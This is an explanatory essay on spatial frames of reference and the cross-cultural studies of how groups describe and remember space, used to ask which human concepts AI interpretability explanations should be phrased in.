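# Which human conceptual scheme should AI explanations be translated into?

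## What are spatial frames of reference, and what does it mean to explain a model in human concepts?

A spatial frame of reference is a coordinate system that people use to say or remember where something is. "Left of the bowl" uses one such system and "east of the bowl" uses another, and groups of people differ in which they favour, even for objects on a table. These differences make space a useful test case for explaining AI systems. Explaining a system means restating what it does in concepts that people already have, such as "left", "red" or "tumour". Because people do not all have the same concepts, an explanation always uses some people's concepts, and it may suit some readers, or some systems, better than others.

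### One fork, three descriptions

*Can language restructure cognition?* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2004), a survey of how languages describe space, uses the example of a fork and a spoon on a table. An English speaker says the fork is to the left of the spoon. A speaker of Arrernte, an Australian language, says it is north of the spoon. Speakers of Mopan, a Mayan language of Belize, can say it is at the spoon's nose. All three are correct descriptions of the same arrangement.

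The English sentence uses the relative frame, which gives location by the axes of a viewer's body. The Arrernte sentence uses the absolute frame (many authors say "geocentric"), which relies on fixed bearings in the environment. The bearings here are compass directions, but "uphill" can also be one. The Mopan sentence uses the intrinsic frame, which relies on the parts of the reference object, here the spoon.

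The differences show as soon as something moves. Suppose the tip of the spoon's bowl counts as its nose and points at the fork.

| What happens | Relative | Intrinsic | Absolute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | left of the spoon | at the spoon's nose | north of the spoon |
| The viewer walks round to the far side | **right** of the spoon | at the spoon's nose | north of the spoon |
| Someone turns the spoon end for end | left of the spoon | at the spoon's **handle** | north of the spoon |
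| Someone turns the whole table halfway round | **right** of the spoon | at the spoon's nose | **south** of the spoon |

Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, gets the same pattern from a ball and a chair. Only the relative description depends on where the viewer stands, and only the intrinsic one depends on which way the spoon points. The absolute description survives both changes and fails when the fork and spoon swing round together against the compass. (This is why experimenters in the field spend so much of their time turning people round.)

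The frames also differ in how many things a description relates. In Levinson's analysis, an intrinsic description relates the thing being located (F) to a reference object (G). It has the form R(F, G), where R usually names a part of G. A relative description adds a viewpoint (V), so its form is R(F, G, V). Without V, the phrase "left of the spoon" has no definite meaning. An absolute description also has the form R(F, G), but R is a bearing that stays the same everywhere.

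The frame of reference affects what a listener can infer. If the fork is north of the spoon and a cup is north of the fork, then the cup is north of the spoon, and the spoon is south of the fork. Left and right support the same reasoning as long as the viewer stays put. The intrinsic frame does not. If the fork is at the spoon's nose, a listener can't infer which part of the fork the spoon is near.

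Majid and colleagues class "The fork is in front of me" as intrinsic, because it relates only the fork and the speaker. The speaker is a reference object that has a front, like a truck. The sentence is easy to mistake for a relative one because it mentions the speaker's body. "The fork is in front of the spoon" is relative when it describes the scene from a viewer's position, because it relates the fork, the spoon and the viewer.

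The viewer can also be someone other than the speaker. A speaker can ask Bill, who is across the table, for the fork to the right of the spoon and mean Bill's right. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024), a study of AI models that handle both pictures and text, distinguishes relative frames centred on the speaker from those centred on the addressee.

Each frame covers a family of conventions. A tree has no front of its own, so speakers have to give it one before they can say that a cat is "in front of the tree." English speakers give it a front that faces the viewer, so the cat is between the viewer and the tree. Levinson reports that Hausa speakers give it a front that faces the same way the viewer does, so in the equivalent Hausa sentence the cat is on the far side of the tree. Languages also differ in how they assign parts to objects in the intrinsic frame. In English,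 the front of a television is the side people watch, and the front of a car is the end that leads when it drives. Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, assigns an object's parts by its shape, with little regard for its use.

Absolute systems are often based on the landscape. The land around Tenejapa, where Levinson worked with Tzeltal speakers, slopes down roughly to the north, and "downhill" has come to mean approximately north, even on flat ground. Tenejapans still point in the same compass direction for "downhill" when they are away from home. People who use such a system must keep track of their bearings all the time, even indoors.

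### Egocentric, allocentric, and a warning about the second word

Psychologists and neuroscientists often divide frames more coarsely, into two kinds. An egocentric frame takes its axes from one's own body, and an allocentric frame takes them from anything else, such as the compass, a hillside or a sofa.

Levinson matches the relative frame with egocentric, and the intrinsic and absolute frames with allocentric. This works for typical cases, which is all Levinson intends, but Shusterman and Li show in *A framework for work on frames of reference* that the two classifications cut across each other. "The ball is to the left of me" is intrinsic, because it relates two things, and also egocentric. The manuscript *Reference frames in language and cognition* calls this case the "direct" frame. "The mug is to the left of the computer, from your side" is relative, but it is allocentric for the speaker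 because the axes belong to someone else's body. "The ball is north of me" is also allocentric, even though it mentions the speaker, because the speaker's body doesn't determine which way north is.

A bigger problem is that authors use "allocentric" for different things. Pitt (2025), in *One Action, Two Reference Frames*, reserves it for frames based on the surroundings, such as east–west or uphill–downhill. This is close to "absolute" as defined above. Filimon (2015), in *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, applies it to any location relative to another external object, and treats "object-centered" and "world-centered" as synonyms.

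Recent AI papers mostly use "allocentric" in a different sense. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a sofa that faces the viewer, with a plant on the viewer's left and the sofa's own right. It uses "allocentric" to mean the sofa's right, which is the intrinsic frame. *Allocentric Perceiver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the allocentric system as a world-centred map in the brain, but illustrates it with a bartender who asks a waiter for "the beer on my right", which depends on the bartender's body, not on a world-centred map.

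So saying that a model is poor at allocentric reasoning might mean that it cannot work out a sofa's right-hand side, or that it cannot keep track of north. A model could have either skill without the other. The terms "intrinsic" and "absolute" are safer where the distinction matters.

Filimon also questions the whole division, suggesting that all spatial representation in the brain may depend on egocentric frames. One example is a window that is left of the door from outside the house but right of it from inside. "Left of the door" is an ordinary relative description and ought to flip, so this example is weaker evidence than it seems. The more interesting example is that even compass directions seem to depend on the body, since people find it harder to point towards Moscow from an upside-down map of Germany, presumably because they first turn the map upright in their heads. But this bears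 on how brains compute directions. Someone could accept Filimon's view of the brain and still agree that "north of the spoon" and "left of the spoon" are true under different conditions, which is all that matters for the definitions here.

### Restating a model in human concepts

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very large number of intermediate values, its internal activity. These values have no names. Explaining the network means restating its behaviour, or some of its internal activity, in concepts a person has.

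Saliency maps, an older style of explanation, barely do this. They highlight the pixels that mattered most for a decision. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive". A saliency map will highlight the car, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the presence of a car, its being red or its being sporty, so it gives little idea of what the network would do with the next picture.

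A concept-based explanation describes a model's behaviour or internals using named human concepts. In a simple version, it lists a pair (w, m) for each concept, where m is how strongly the concept is present in the input and w is its weight in the prediction. If the weights in the car example were 3 for "red", 0.2 for "car" and 0.1 for "sporty", a reader could conclude that the network responds mainly to redness, and would expect it to accept a red bicycle and reject a blue sports car.

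Some networks compute a set of concepts first and make their predictions from those alone, so the explanation comes with the prediction. In an ordinary network, nobody organised the activity around concepts, so researchers have to look for them afterwards. A common tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activity. To test whether a vision model registers that a fork is left of a spoon, for instance, they could record its activity on a thousand photographs, label each photograph "left" or "not left", and train the probe to predict the label from the activity. If the probe also does well on new photographs, the activity contains the information, but the model may not use it. The result also doesn't show what other information the activity contains, because a probe can only find the property that a person chose to label.

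An explanation can also read well and be wrong, so researchers measure its fidelity, which here means the share of cases in which it correctly predicts what the model does. If "it accepts red things" correctly predicts the car network's answer on 90 pictures out of 100, its fidelity on those pictures is 90%. Its fidelity on a different hundred pictures could be higher or lower.

Fidelity measures how well an explanation fits the model, but an explanation must also fit its reader. Marconato and colleagues point out that "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines an organ) may be essential in explaining a diagnosis to a doctor but meaningless to the patient. They conclude that a representation is interpretable only to the extent that the particular person receiving it can understand it. Even familiar words can be misunderstood, because the reader may attach a different concept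 to a label than the one behind it. For example, an English speaker and a Hausa speaker could both accept a word-for-word translation of "the cat is in front of the tree" and then look for the cat on opposite sides of the tree.

### Two questions

A conceptual scheme is the set of concepts that a person or group uses to sort and describe some domain. The doctor and the patient have different schemes for tissue, and English and Arrernte speakers habitually use different schemes to describe a table. A majority scheme is the one that most of a population uses, so using the term requires specifying the population. The relative frame may be the majority scheme for tabletops among English speakers, but it is not the majority scheme among Arrernte speakers.

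Which scheme should an explanation use when people's schemes differ? The case of the doctor and the patient suggests giving each reader an explanation in that reader's own concepts. The choice is harder when a single explanation has to serve everyone, as in a published safety report, or when none of the readers' schemes closely fits what the model is doing.

The other question is whether explaining everything in the most common scheme can hide something that would be plain in a rarer one. Suppose a robot always takes the western of two cups. An observer who thinks in terms of left and right watches it choose 80 times while it faces north and 20 times while it faces south, and reports that it takes the cup on its left. That explanation is correct only when the robot faces north, so its fidelity is 80%, while "it takes the western cup" has a fidelity of 100%.

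The observer could patch the explanation by saying that the robot takes the left cup when the door is behind it and the right cup when it faces the door. This rule predicts every trial correctly, but it describes one habit as two, and it will fail in a room with the door on another side. Worse, if the robot had faced north in all hundred trials, "left" and "west" would both have predicted every choice, and the observer would have had no reason to patch the explanation.

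Conversely, a robot that always takes the cup on its own left would look erratic to an observer who thought only in compass directions, so the example doesn't show that the absolute frame is better in general. The more common scheme can hide a strategy in a strong sense, by being unable to express it at all, or in a weaker sense, by expressing it only in a clumsy form that people are unlikely to think of. The original cup example is the weaker kind, since left and right can describe the strategy with enough added detail about the room.

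## How differently do human groups describe and remember space?

Speakers of some languages could not describe the robot as taking "the left cup". Tzeltal has words for the left hand and the right hand, but speakers use them only for parts of the body. To distinguish two cups on a table, they use "uphill" and "downhill". Guugu Yimithirr, an Aboriginal language of Australia, also has no words for left and right in space, and its speakers give directions with terms much like north, south, east and west. Dutch and English speakers have compass words too, but use them mostly for towns and coastlines.

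The habit extends to gesture. *Returning the tables* (Levinson, Kita and colleagues, 2002) cites John Haviland's report of two tellings of one story, two years apart, in an Australian Aboriginal community. The gestures in both tellings kept every compass direction, including that of a boat that rolled over to the west. This is hard to explain unless the directions were part of the memory.

Levinson estimates that about a third of the world's languages use absolute frames even at small scale. But by 2002 his group had compared just over 20 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages in detail.

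### Describing a photograph to someone who cannot see it

A dictionary shows which spatial words a language has, but not which ones people normally use. To find that out, Pederson, Danziger and colleagues (1998), in *Semantic Typology and Spatial Conceptualization*, ran a director-matcher game in thirteen language communities from ten language families. Two players sit side by side with a screen between them, each with the same twelve colour photographs in a different order. The director describes each photograph in turn, and the matcher tries to find the same one, asking as many questions as they like. The screen hides gestures as well as pictures, so the players have to put everything into words.

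Six photographs in the key set show a toy man and a toy tree. The man is on the viewer's left in three of them and on the viewer's right in the other three, and he faces various ways. In one, he stands on the right and looks out at the viewer. Directors from five communities located the man or the tree in that photograph as follows:

| Language | Description | Frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch | the man is to the right of the tree | relative |
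| Arrernte | the man is on the east side | absolute |
| Tzeltal | the tree is uphill, the man downhill | absolute |
| Longgu (Solomon Islands) | the tree is on the inland side | absolute |
| Mopan | the bush is to the right | intrinsic |

The Mopan description refers to the toy man's own right. Because he is facing the viewer, his right is on the viewer's left, so the description only seems to contradict the Dutch one.

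Because the words differ so much, Pederson and colleagues compared what each description rules out. For players who face north, "the man is in the west" picks out the same three photographs as "the man is left of the tree". The researchers call such descriptions functionally equivalent, though the equivalence holds only while the players face north.

Players in eleven of the thirteen communities distinguished the photographs with the man on the left from those with him on the right. Dutch and Japanese players did it with the relative frame, and Arrernte, Tzeltal and Longgu players with the absolute frame. The other six communities used a mixture. (All of them used intrinsic descriptions as well.)

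Speakers of Mopan and of Kilivila, a language of Papua New Guinea, did not make the distinction. "The bush is at his chest" is true of two photographs that are mirror images of each other. In the game, all three Mopan pairs matched one of these photographs with the other, and no matcher asked for a detail that would have told them apart. Dutch and Arrernte players would routinely distinguish the two, though each group would use different terms.

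The thirteen communities were places where the researchers already did fieldwork, so this sample can't be used to check Levinson's estimate of a third. Some of the classifications also rest on little data, such as the one for Longgu, which comes from a single pair of players.

### Rebuilding a row of animals

People might describe a table in one frame and remember it in another. To test this, Pederson and colleagues used a task called animals-in-a-row. An experimenter stands three plastic farm animals in a row, all facing either the participant's left or right. The participant studies them for as long as they like, and then the experimenter clears them away.

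In practice rounds, the participant rebuilds the row on the same table. Both frames produce the same row there, so the practice favours neither. In the five scored rounds, the participant waits 30 seconds, turns round, walks to a second table a few metres away and hears only "Make it again, just the same".

Suppose the participant faces north at the first table and the animals face right, which is east. At the second table, the participant faces south. A participant who remembered the animals as facing right will now point them west, while one who remembered them as facing east will point them left. Both rows are right answers, and the experimenter doesn't correct either one.

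Participants mostly think about getting the animals in the right order, while the experimenter is interested in which way the animals face. Of the 16 Arrernte participants, 14 could name a trick they had used to remember the order, but only seven could name one for the direction, and only two of those seven had used words. Some were surprised that the direction had changed between rounds. These reports make it less likely that people were simply reciting "east, east, east" on the way to the second table.

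The main comparison covered 40 Dutch, 16 Japanese, 27 Tzeltal, 16 Arrernte and 16 Longgu speakers. Pederson and colleagues excluded ten people who faced the animals the same way in every round, such as towards the window, whatever they had seen. Among the rest, speakers from the three absolute communities averaged 4.02 absolute responses out of five, and the Dutch and Japanese speakers averaged 0.50. Sixteen of the 27 Tzeltal speakers gave an absolute response every time.

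That is a very large difference, but eight of the ten excluded people came from the absolute communities, so the average describes those communities slightly less well than it describes the Dutch and Japanese. Literacy, schooling, age and gender did not reliably predict responses within a community. But the Dutch and Japanese had more schooling overall, and Pederson and colleagues say they have not shown causation.

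### Blinds, ducks and the landmark objection

Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, objected that the groups had done the task in different surroundings as well as different languages. The Tzeltal speakers in the original experiments worked outdoors on their hill, near a large house, while the Dutch speakers worked in a laboratory room. Perhaps anyone who can see a hill and a house will use them as landmarks.

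So Li and Gleitman kept the language constant and changed the surroundings. Their participants were English-speaking students at the University of Pennsylvania. Eight of them played a version of the director-matcher game and gave relative descriptions 82% of the time, intrinsic ones 18% of the time and no absolute ones. Other students did animals-in-a-row in one of three settings. Ten sat in a bare room with the blinds down, and nearly all of them rebuilt the row relatively. Ten sat in the same room with the blinds up and the university library in view, and 20 worked on a campus lawn. In both of these groups, about half rebuilt the row relatively and half absolutely. The difference between blinds up and blinds down fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), but the lawn group differed reliably from the blinds-down group.

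In a further experiment, identical toy pairs of kissing ducks served as landmarks on the two tables. On the first table, the ducks stood at the south end, to the student's right. On the second, they stood either to the student's right again or at the south end again. Students whose ducks stayed on the right behaved like the Dutch group, and students whose ducks stayed in the south behaved like the Tzeltal group.

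Li and Gleitman also argued that "make it the same" is ambiguous, so participants guess what the experimenter means from how people around them usually talk. On this view, language affects how people interpret the instruction but not how they remember the animals. They added that the absolute communities were also less schooled and more isolated, and that shared local landmarks might explain both how people there talk and how they solve the task.

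Levinson and colleagues replied that Li and Gleitman had confused two frames. A student may well remember that the animals faced the ducks. That is an intrinsic description, which English speakers use all the time, and it requires no sense of where south is. But if the ducks are at the south end of both tables, animals that face the ducks also face south, so the student seems to have used the absolute frame. A half turn therefore can't show whether the student used the intrinsic frame or the absolute one. Levinson and colleagues repeated the experiments with variations designed to distinguish the two frames, and concluded that the results fitted their own view.

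This is a good answer to the duck experiment, and it could also explain the library result, since a student can remember animals as facing a building. It is a weaker answer to the objection that the groups did the task in different places. The obvious way to address that objection is to test both groups in similar places, with a turn that separates all three frames of reference.

### A quarter turn round a school

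Haun, Rapold and colleagues (2011), in *Plasticity of human spatial cognition*, did this with 12 Dutch children and 12 children of the Hai||om, a hunter-gatherer people of northern Namibia. Most were eight or nine. Speakers of both languages can use all three frames, but for small objects the Dutch mostly use the relative frame and the Hai||om mostly use the absolute one. All the children went to primary school in their first language and did the task outdoors beside their school. The two school buildings were similar in size and both ran east to west.

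Each child faced south at a table on one side of the school, memorised a row of animals, walked round the building and faced west at a table on the other side. Take a row that faced right at the first table, which was west and away from the school. At the second table there were three correct answers:

- An egocentric answer kept the animals facing the child's right, which was now north.
- A geocentric answer kept them facing west, which was now straight ahead of the child.
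- An object-centred answer kept them facing away from the school, which was now towards the child.

All 12 Dutch children mainly gave egocentric answers. Ten of the 12 Hai||om children mainly gave geocentric ones, one used the school as the reference object and one was inconsistent. Haun and colleagues then made the task harder, with six toys spread out in two dimensions and facing different ways. On this task, all 12 Hai||om children gave geocentric answers and all 12 Dutch children gave egocentric ones. If the Hai||om children had been suppressing a natural egocentric habit to follow custom, the harder task should have led them to give more egocentric answers.

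These results are hard to explain by landmarks. The Dutch children ignored a school building right between the two tables, whereas about half of Li and Gleitman's students had responded to a library across the street. Surroundings can clearly influence some people, but they don't produce the difference between these two groups. It is unclear whether language does, because Dutch villagers and Namibian hunter-gatherers also differ in many other ways.

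### Hidden cups, and what apes do

In an earlier study, *Cognitive Cladistics and Cultural Override in Hominid Spatial Cognition*, the same group (Haun, Rapold and colleagues, 2006) tested which rule people learn most easily when only one answer is right. They placed five identical cups on each of two tables, arranged like the five dots on a die. A participant watched the experimenter hide a block under a cup on one table, then moved to the other table, making a half turn, and guessed which cup hid a second block. If the guess was wrong, the experimenter showed them the right cup.

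The correct cup followed one rule for ten trials, then another, then a third, and participants weren't told when the rule changed. Under the egocentric rule, if one block was hidden near the participant and on their left, the next one was too. Under the object-centred rule, the correct cup kept its position relative to the experimenter or to the screen between the tables. Under the geocentric rule, it kept its compass position. Two trials in every ten used the middle cup, where all the rules agree, to check that participants understood the game.

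The analysis covered 12 adults and 12 children from each community. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

| Rule | Dutch, % correct | Namibian, % correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egocentric | 82 | 21 |
| Object-centred | 64 | 38 |
| Geocentric | 61 | 54 |
| Middle cup | 99 | 88 |

Each group did better with the rule that matched its way of talking, but the Dutch scored higher than the Hai||om in every row, including the geocentric one. Haun and colleagues think this is probably because of schooling. The evidence for different habits comes from comparing scores within each column. The table doesn't show that the Hai||om are better than the Dutch at geocentric rules. Dutch participants could learn a geocentric rule within a few trials without being told it, while the Hai||om participants did no better than chance with the egocentric rule.

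In the same paper, Haun and colleagues also looked at what people might prefer before culture has much effect. They gave a simpler version of the task, with three cups in a line, to 12 German four-year-olds and 13 great apes (orangutans, gorillas, bonobos and chimpanzees). This version compared an egocentric rule with an allocentric one. Together, the children and apes guessed correctly 50% of the time under the allocentric rule and 28% of the time under the egocentric rule, where chance was 33%.

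In a follow-up, they rewarded apes for choosing one cup until the choice became a habit, then moved them to the other table. When the habitual cup was at one end, the apes chose the cup in the same place relative to the surroundings more often than they had earlier, by 21 percentage points. They chose the cup on the same side of their body less often, by 16 points.

Haun and colleagues conclude that humans inherit a bias towards locating things by their surroundings, which some cultures then override. They also note that children seem to master absolute terms by about age seven at the latest, while those who grow up with left and right may not fully master these terms until about eleven. The samples are small, with only two gorillas in the first ape experiment, and a test with three cups in a line can't distinguish the use of compass directions from the use of nearby landmarks. The apes may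 have been relying on the screen or the experimenter rather than a sense of direction in the larger world. Still, the results count against the assumption, which goes back to Kant, that left and right are the natural starting point and other systems are departures from it. The relative frame may be the most common one among speakers of European languages without being anyone's default at birth.

### When the task requires the other frame

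To test whether the children could use the frame they didn't prefer, Haun and colleagues told them to switch after the two free tasks beside the school. The Dutch children had to put the western toys back on the western side, and the Hai||om children had to put the toys on the right back on the right. Every child first practised with two toys and a quarter turn, and passed within four attempts. With six toys, the median score fell from 91% to 18% among the Dutch children and from 82% to 18% among the Hai||om. Only three Dutch children produced mainly geocentric arrangements, and only two Hai||om children produced mainly egocentric ones.

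Part of this could come from switching, since the children had just spent several rounds doing it their own way. So Haun and colleagues gave 16 other Hai||om children explicit instructions from the start. The half who began with compass directions had a median score of 96%, while the half who began with left and right had a median of 43%. Working indoors or outdoors made no reliable difference. The gap between the two halves is the best evidence that habit affects skill as well as choice. The ambiguity of "make it the same" can't explain it, because the instructions named the frame. No Dutch group did this version, so it is unknown how much of the Dutch drop came from switching.

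In *Spatial reasoning in Tenejapan Mayans* (Li, Abarbanell and colleagues, 2011), Tzeltal speakers did much better with an egocentric task. In one experiment, participants memorised a card with two coloured dots, carried it in a closed box to a second table, making a half turn on the way, and picked out the card that lay the same way as the one in the box. Those who turned the box with their bodies, so that the dot on their left stayed on their left, did slightly better than those who kept it lined up with the room. In another experiment, participants had to remember a path, and adding segments to it hurt performance more when they had to keep track of the room than when they could rely on their own bodies.

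Bohnemeyer and Levinson, in *Framing Whorf*, accept that Tzeltal speakers can solve egocentric problems, but deny that solving them required the relative frame. A participant with the box could remember that the red dot was near the right hand. That description is egocentric but uses the intrinsic frame, like "the ball is to the left of me", and Tzeltal speakers can easily say such things. They also argue that the comparison was uneven, because people can feel where their hands are but have to work to keep track of a room while they turn. Finally, they point out that Li and colleagues got the original result, a strong preference for the absolute frame, when they repeated the original open-ended task with Tzeltal speakers.

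Their case against the ambiguity argument is weaker. They say that someone who has to set up a desk "the same way" against the opposite wall would be very unlikely to ask whether this means left to right or north to south. But in Li and Gleitman's experiments, when landmarks were in view, 70% of students asked for roughly this kind of clarification. Some people do find the instruction ambiguous in some settings, even if ambiguity can't explain the whole pattern.

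Both sides now accept that the groups differ in which frame they choose when a task leaves the choice open, and neither claims that people are confined to that frame. They still disagree about whether talking in a frame trains people to remember in it, or whether terrain, schooling and ways of life shape both how they talk and how they remember. A comparison of Tamil speakers in southern India comes close to a test, because they share a language but differ in which frame they habitually use. Their choices matched their own way of talking on one reasoning task, but not on animals-in-a-row. However, most of the relative speakers lived in the city and most of the absolute speakers in the countryside, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. These preferences can also change, as the one among the Hai||om later did.

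How well people manage in an unfamiliar frame of reference depends on the task. The children managed easily with two toys but not with six, and for some problems even training barely helps. Bohnemeyer and Levinson describe an earlier experiment in which people had to tell a shape from its mirror image, which is hard to do by relating the shape to one's own hands. Dutch speakers did it reliably. Only one of 16 Tzeltal speakers learned to do it, and 13 still accepted the mirror image as a match after explicit instruction.

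## Does each group think in one fixed frame?

Telling a shape from its mirror image requires telling left from right, as did most of the experiments described so far. In animals-in-a-row, the animals always faced the participant's left or right. If left and right are unusually hard to tell apart, this task tests the egocentric frame where it is weakest. A group that looks geocentric on it might look different if the row ran towards or away from the participant.

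### Left and right are harder than near and far

Pitt, Carstensen and colleagues (2022), in *Different reference frames on different axes*, tested 30 adults from the Tsimane', a people who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Five identical cups stood in a line on a table, sometimes running from the participant's left to their right and sometimes from near to far. The experimenter touched one cup and the participant touched it too. The participant then made a half turn to a second table with five more cups and touched the one in the "same" position.

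Over all the trials, 50% of answers were egocentric, 46% were allocentric and 4% fitted neither. This near-even split combines two opposite preferences, which depended on the direction of the line. Excluding the answers that fitted neither frame, 71% were allocentric when the line ran left to right, and 76% were egocentric when it ran near to far. Two-thirds of the participants showed this reversal individually.

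In a second task, 25 of the same people rebuilt rows of three small objects, such as a pen and a spoon. They gave egocentric answers 86% of the time for near-to-far rows. For left-to-right rows they gave allocentric answers 62% of the time, which isn't reliably different from chance. So the difference between the two axes is better established than the allocentric preference for left-to-right rows.

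Most participants knew the words, since 92% correctly labelled their own left and right hands. Pitt and colleagues suggest a perceptual cause instead. People confuse shapes with their left-right mirror images, such as "b" and "d", more than with upside-down ones, and researchers have found mirror confusion in macaques, rats and octopuses too. Learning to read reduces this confusion. On this account, people use whichever direction is easiest to perceive or remember, rather than choosing a frame as such. Near and far are easy for everyone, but someone who rarely reads or drives may find "door side" and "window side" easier to keep apart than left and right.

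Some of the evidence fits this well. The difference between the axes was smaller among Tsimane' adults with more schooling. And of nine language groups tested, only the Dutch and Japanese, who are good at telling left from right, preferred the egocentric frame for left-to-right rows. But Dutch and Japanese speakers differ from the other seven groups in many ways. A better test would compare people within one community to see whether those who are better at telling left from right also use the egocentric frame more. Pitt and colleagues knew of no study that had measured this.

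The cup experiment also had two weaknesses. The experimenter and the translator stood on either side of the participant, so they could serve as landmarks for left-to-right lines. Cups in a near-to-far line differ in their distance from the participant, which gives an extra clue that a left-to-right line lacks.

### Two frames in one placement

A later experiment by Pitt dealt with both problems. The experimenter stood beside or behind the participant and turned with them. Each table held 16 cups, four at each corner, with an extra cup in the middle for practice. Distance now mattered on both axes, because each side of the table had some cups closer to its edge and others closer to the middle.

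On each trial, the participant took an object from one cup, made a half turn to the second table and put the object in the "same" cup there. Each placement required them to choose both left or right and near or far. Suppose a participant faces north and takes the object from the far left corner, the north-west. The table below shows where the object can go after the turn, and how often 42 Tsimane' adults and 68 students at the University of California, Berkeley, gave each kind of response.

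| Frame for left–right | Frame for near–far | Corner chosen | Tsimane' | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egocentric | Egocentric | far left (south-east) | 19% | 58% |
| Allocentric | Allocentric | near right (north-west) | 22% | 16% |
| Allocentric | Egocentric | far right (south-west) | 48% | 25% |
| Egocentric | Allocentric | near left (north-east) | 11% | 1% |

In 59% of responses, the Tsimane' mixed two frames in one placement. That figure proves little on its own, since someone who picked a frame at random for each axis would mix them half the time. But the mixture that the mirror-image account predicts was more than four times as common as the other, which is better evidence.

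The Tsimane' figures are close to what we would expect if people chose a frame for each axis separately. Their responses were allocentric on the left–right axis 70% of the time and egocentric on the near–far axis 67% of the time. If the two choices were independent, 47% of responses (70% of 67%) would combine them in this way, and 48% did. The same calculation for the US students gives 34%, but the actual figure was 25%, so they tended to use one frame for the whole placement.

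Still, a quarter of the US responses showed the main mixture, even though the students' language and surroundings both favour left and right and the room had no windows. In a similar room, nearly all of Li and Gleitman's students used the relative frame. Individual Berkeley students were consistent from trial to trial, so the mixed responses probably came mostly from a minority who regularly mixed the frames.

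As with the ducks, "allocentric" here may mean only "on the door side". But that makes the mixture easy to recognise, because an English speaker might ordinarily say "the far cup, on the door side", which fits neither a purely egocentric nor a purely geocentric scheme.

People can also use one frame for where a thing is and another for which way it faces. Pitt and colleagues had 18 pairs of Tsimane' adults play a director-matcher game with a toy chicken and a toy pig. Their descriptions showed the same difference between the axes as the memory tasks, but more weakly. They differed more between position and facing direction. Directors mostly used egocentric terms for position (76%), as in "the pig is toward me", and allocentric terms for facing direction (70%), as in "the animals are facing the door".

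Speakers of Murrinhpatha, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, did something similar from memory. According to *Reference frames in language and cognition*, when they rebuilt a row of animals they often kept its left-to-right order but pointed the animals in the original compass direction. Most studies that use this task record only which way the animals face. Such a study would have classed the Murrinhpatha speakers as geocentric and missed half of what they did. (The two kinds of answer don't always come apart. In the Tsimane' rows, position and direction agreed for 92% of the objects.)

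### The same village twenty years later

The clearest example of a geocentric group in the previous section was the Hai||om children who rebuilt rows of animals beside their school in 2005. Kısa, Stengelin and colleagues went back to the same Namibian village in 2023, expecting to confirm the result with adults (*Cognitive change without linguistic change*). Thirty adults aged 23 to 66 did the animals-in-a-row task with the same quarter turn as the children, from south to west.

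After this quarter turn, the participant's left–right line runs north–south, so a row laid along it is egocentric and a row laid along the east–west line is geocentric. Some people laid the row along one of these lines but pointed the animals the wrong way, and Kısa and colleagues counted these answers separately. In 2023, 95% of answers were on the egocentric line, and 28 of the 30 people used it every time.

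Such a complete reversal is suspicious, and the two tests differed. In 2005, children stood at the tables, walked 20 metres between them and had one practice trial. In 2023, adults sat on chairs, walked about five metres and practised before every trial. So in 2025 the researchers repeated the 2005 procedure at the same school building. They tested 12 children aged 7 to 11 and nine of the 12 participants from 2005 (the other three had moved away).

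| Participants | Egocentric line, right way | Egocentric line, reversed | Geocentric line, either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children, 2005 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Adults, 2023 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Children, 2025 | 47% | 8% | 45% |
| The 2005 children as adults, 2025 | 30% | 14% | 56% |

The shift was much smaller in the stricter test. Neither of the 2025 groups had a clear preference. Among the children, six gave only egocentric answers, three gave only geocentric ones and three gave both. The nine adults split evenly among these three patterns.

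Two years of history can't explain why one set-up produced 95% egocentric answers and the other about half. Kısa and colleagues suggest that the chair may have mattered, because it turns with the person sitting on it, but they did not test this. Whatever the reason, small details of procedure seem to change the result by 40 percentage points or more, so the 2023 figure is a poor measure of how much the village changed.

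The 2025 figures are better evidence that it did change. Growing up might have made the original participants more egocentric, but it can't explain the new children's answers, because they were the same age as the original participants had been when first tested. Chance differences between samples might explain the new children's answers, but not why six of the nine original participants now gave at least some egocentric answers when none had before. The 2005 result is also unlikely to be a fluke, because several other studies, with different tasks and with adults as well as children, had found the Hai||om to be geocentric. But the samples are small, and all the participants come from one village of 200 to 300 people.

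Kısa and colleagues think the most likely cause is material culture, meaning the objects people use every day. They suggest that objects might encourage egocentric thinking in two ways. Some objects give left and right different meanings. Drivers must keep to one side of the road, readers turn pages in one direction, and a phone shows the next photograph when its owner swipes in a particular direction. Other objects, such as photographs and screens, show a scene from a single viewpoint, and people nearly always hold them the same way up. Both kinds have become more common in the village. A primary school that opened in 2002 brought books and maps, people travel to towns more often, and the young in particular have more access to screens.

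The best argument for this view is that it fits the 2023 study better than literacy does, which many researchers have credited with making people egocentric. Nearly all the adults in that study were illiterate. The school alone is also unlikely to explain the change, since the children who gave no egocentric answers in 2005 were already attending it. However, nobody measured how much time each participant spent with roads, phones or photographs, so we don't know whether the people with the most exposure changed the most. So far, material culture is only a reasonable guess about what changed.

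### Speech is an unreliable guide to memory

The villagers' memory became more egocentric, but their speech did not. On a different day, most of the participants from 2023 played a director-matcher game with a toy dog and a toy bucket. In 88 trials the players used only geocentric terms, such as "the bucket is to the sunrise of the dog", and in 26 they used only egocentric ones. In the rest they combined the two or used the intrinsic frame.

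Kısa and colleagues compared this with a similar game that other researchers ran in the village in the 1990s, and found no reliable change. They estimate that the share of purely egocentric descriptions fell by 5 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 22 to a rise of 9. A small rise is therefore possible, but not one as large as the rise in egocentric memory.

This is some evidence against the view that talking in a frame trains people to remember in it, which predicts that speech would change first or at the same time. Kısa and colleagues conclude that language did not drive the change among the Hai||om, but allow that it may elsewhere. Repeating the speech game in 2025, when the shift in memory looked smaller, would have helped.

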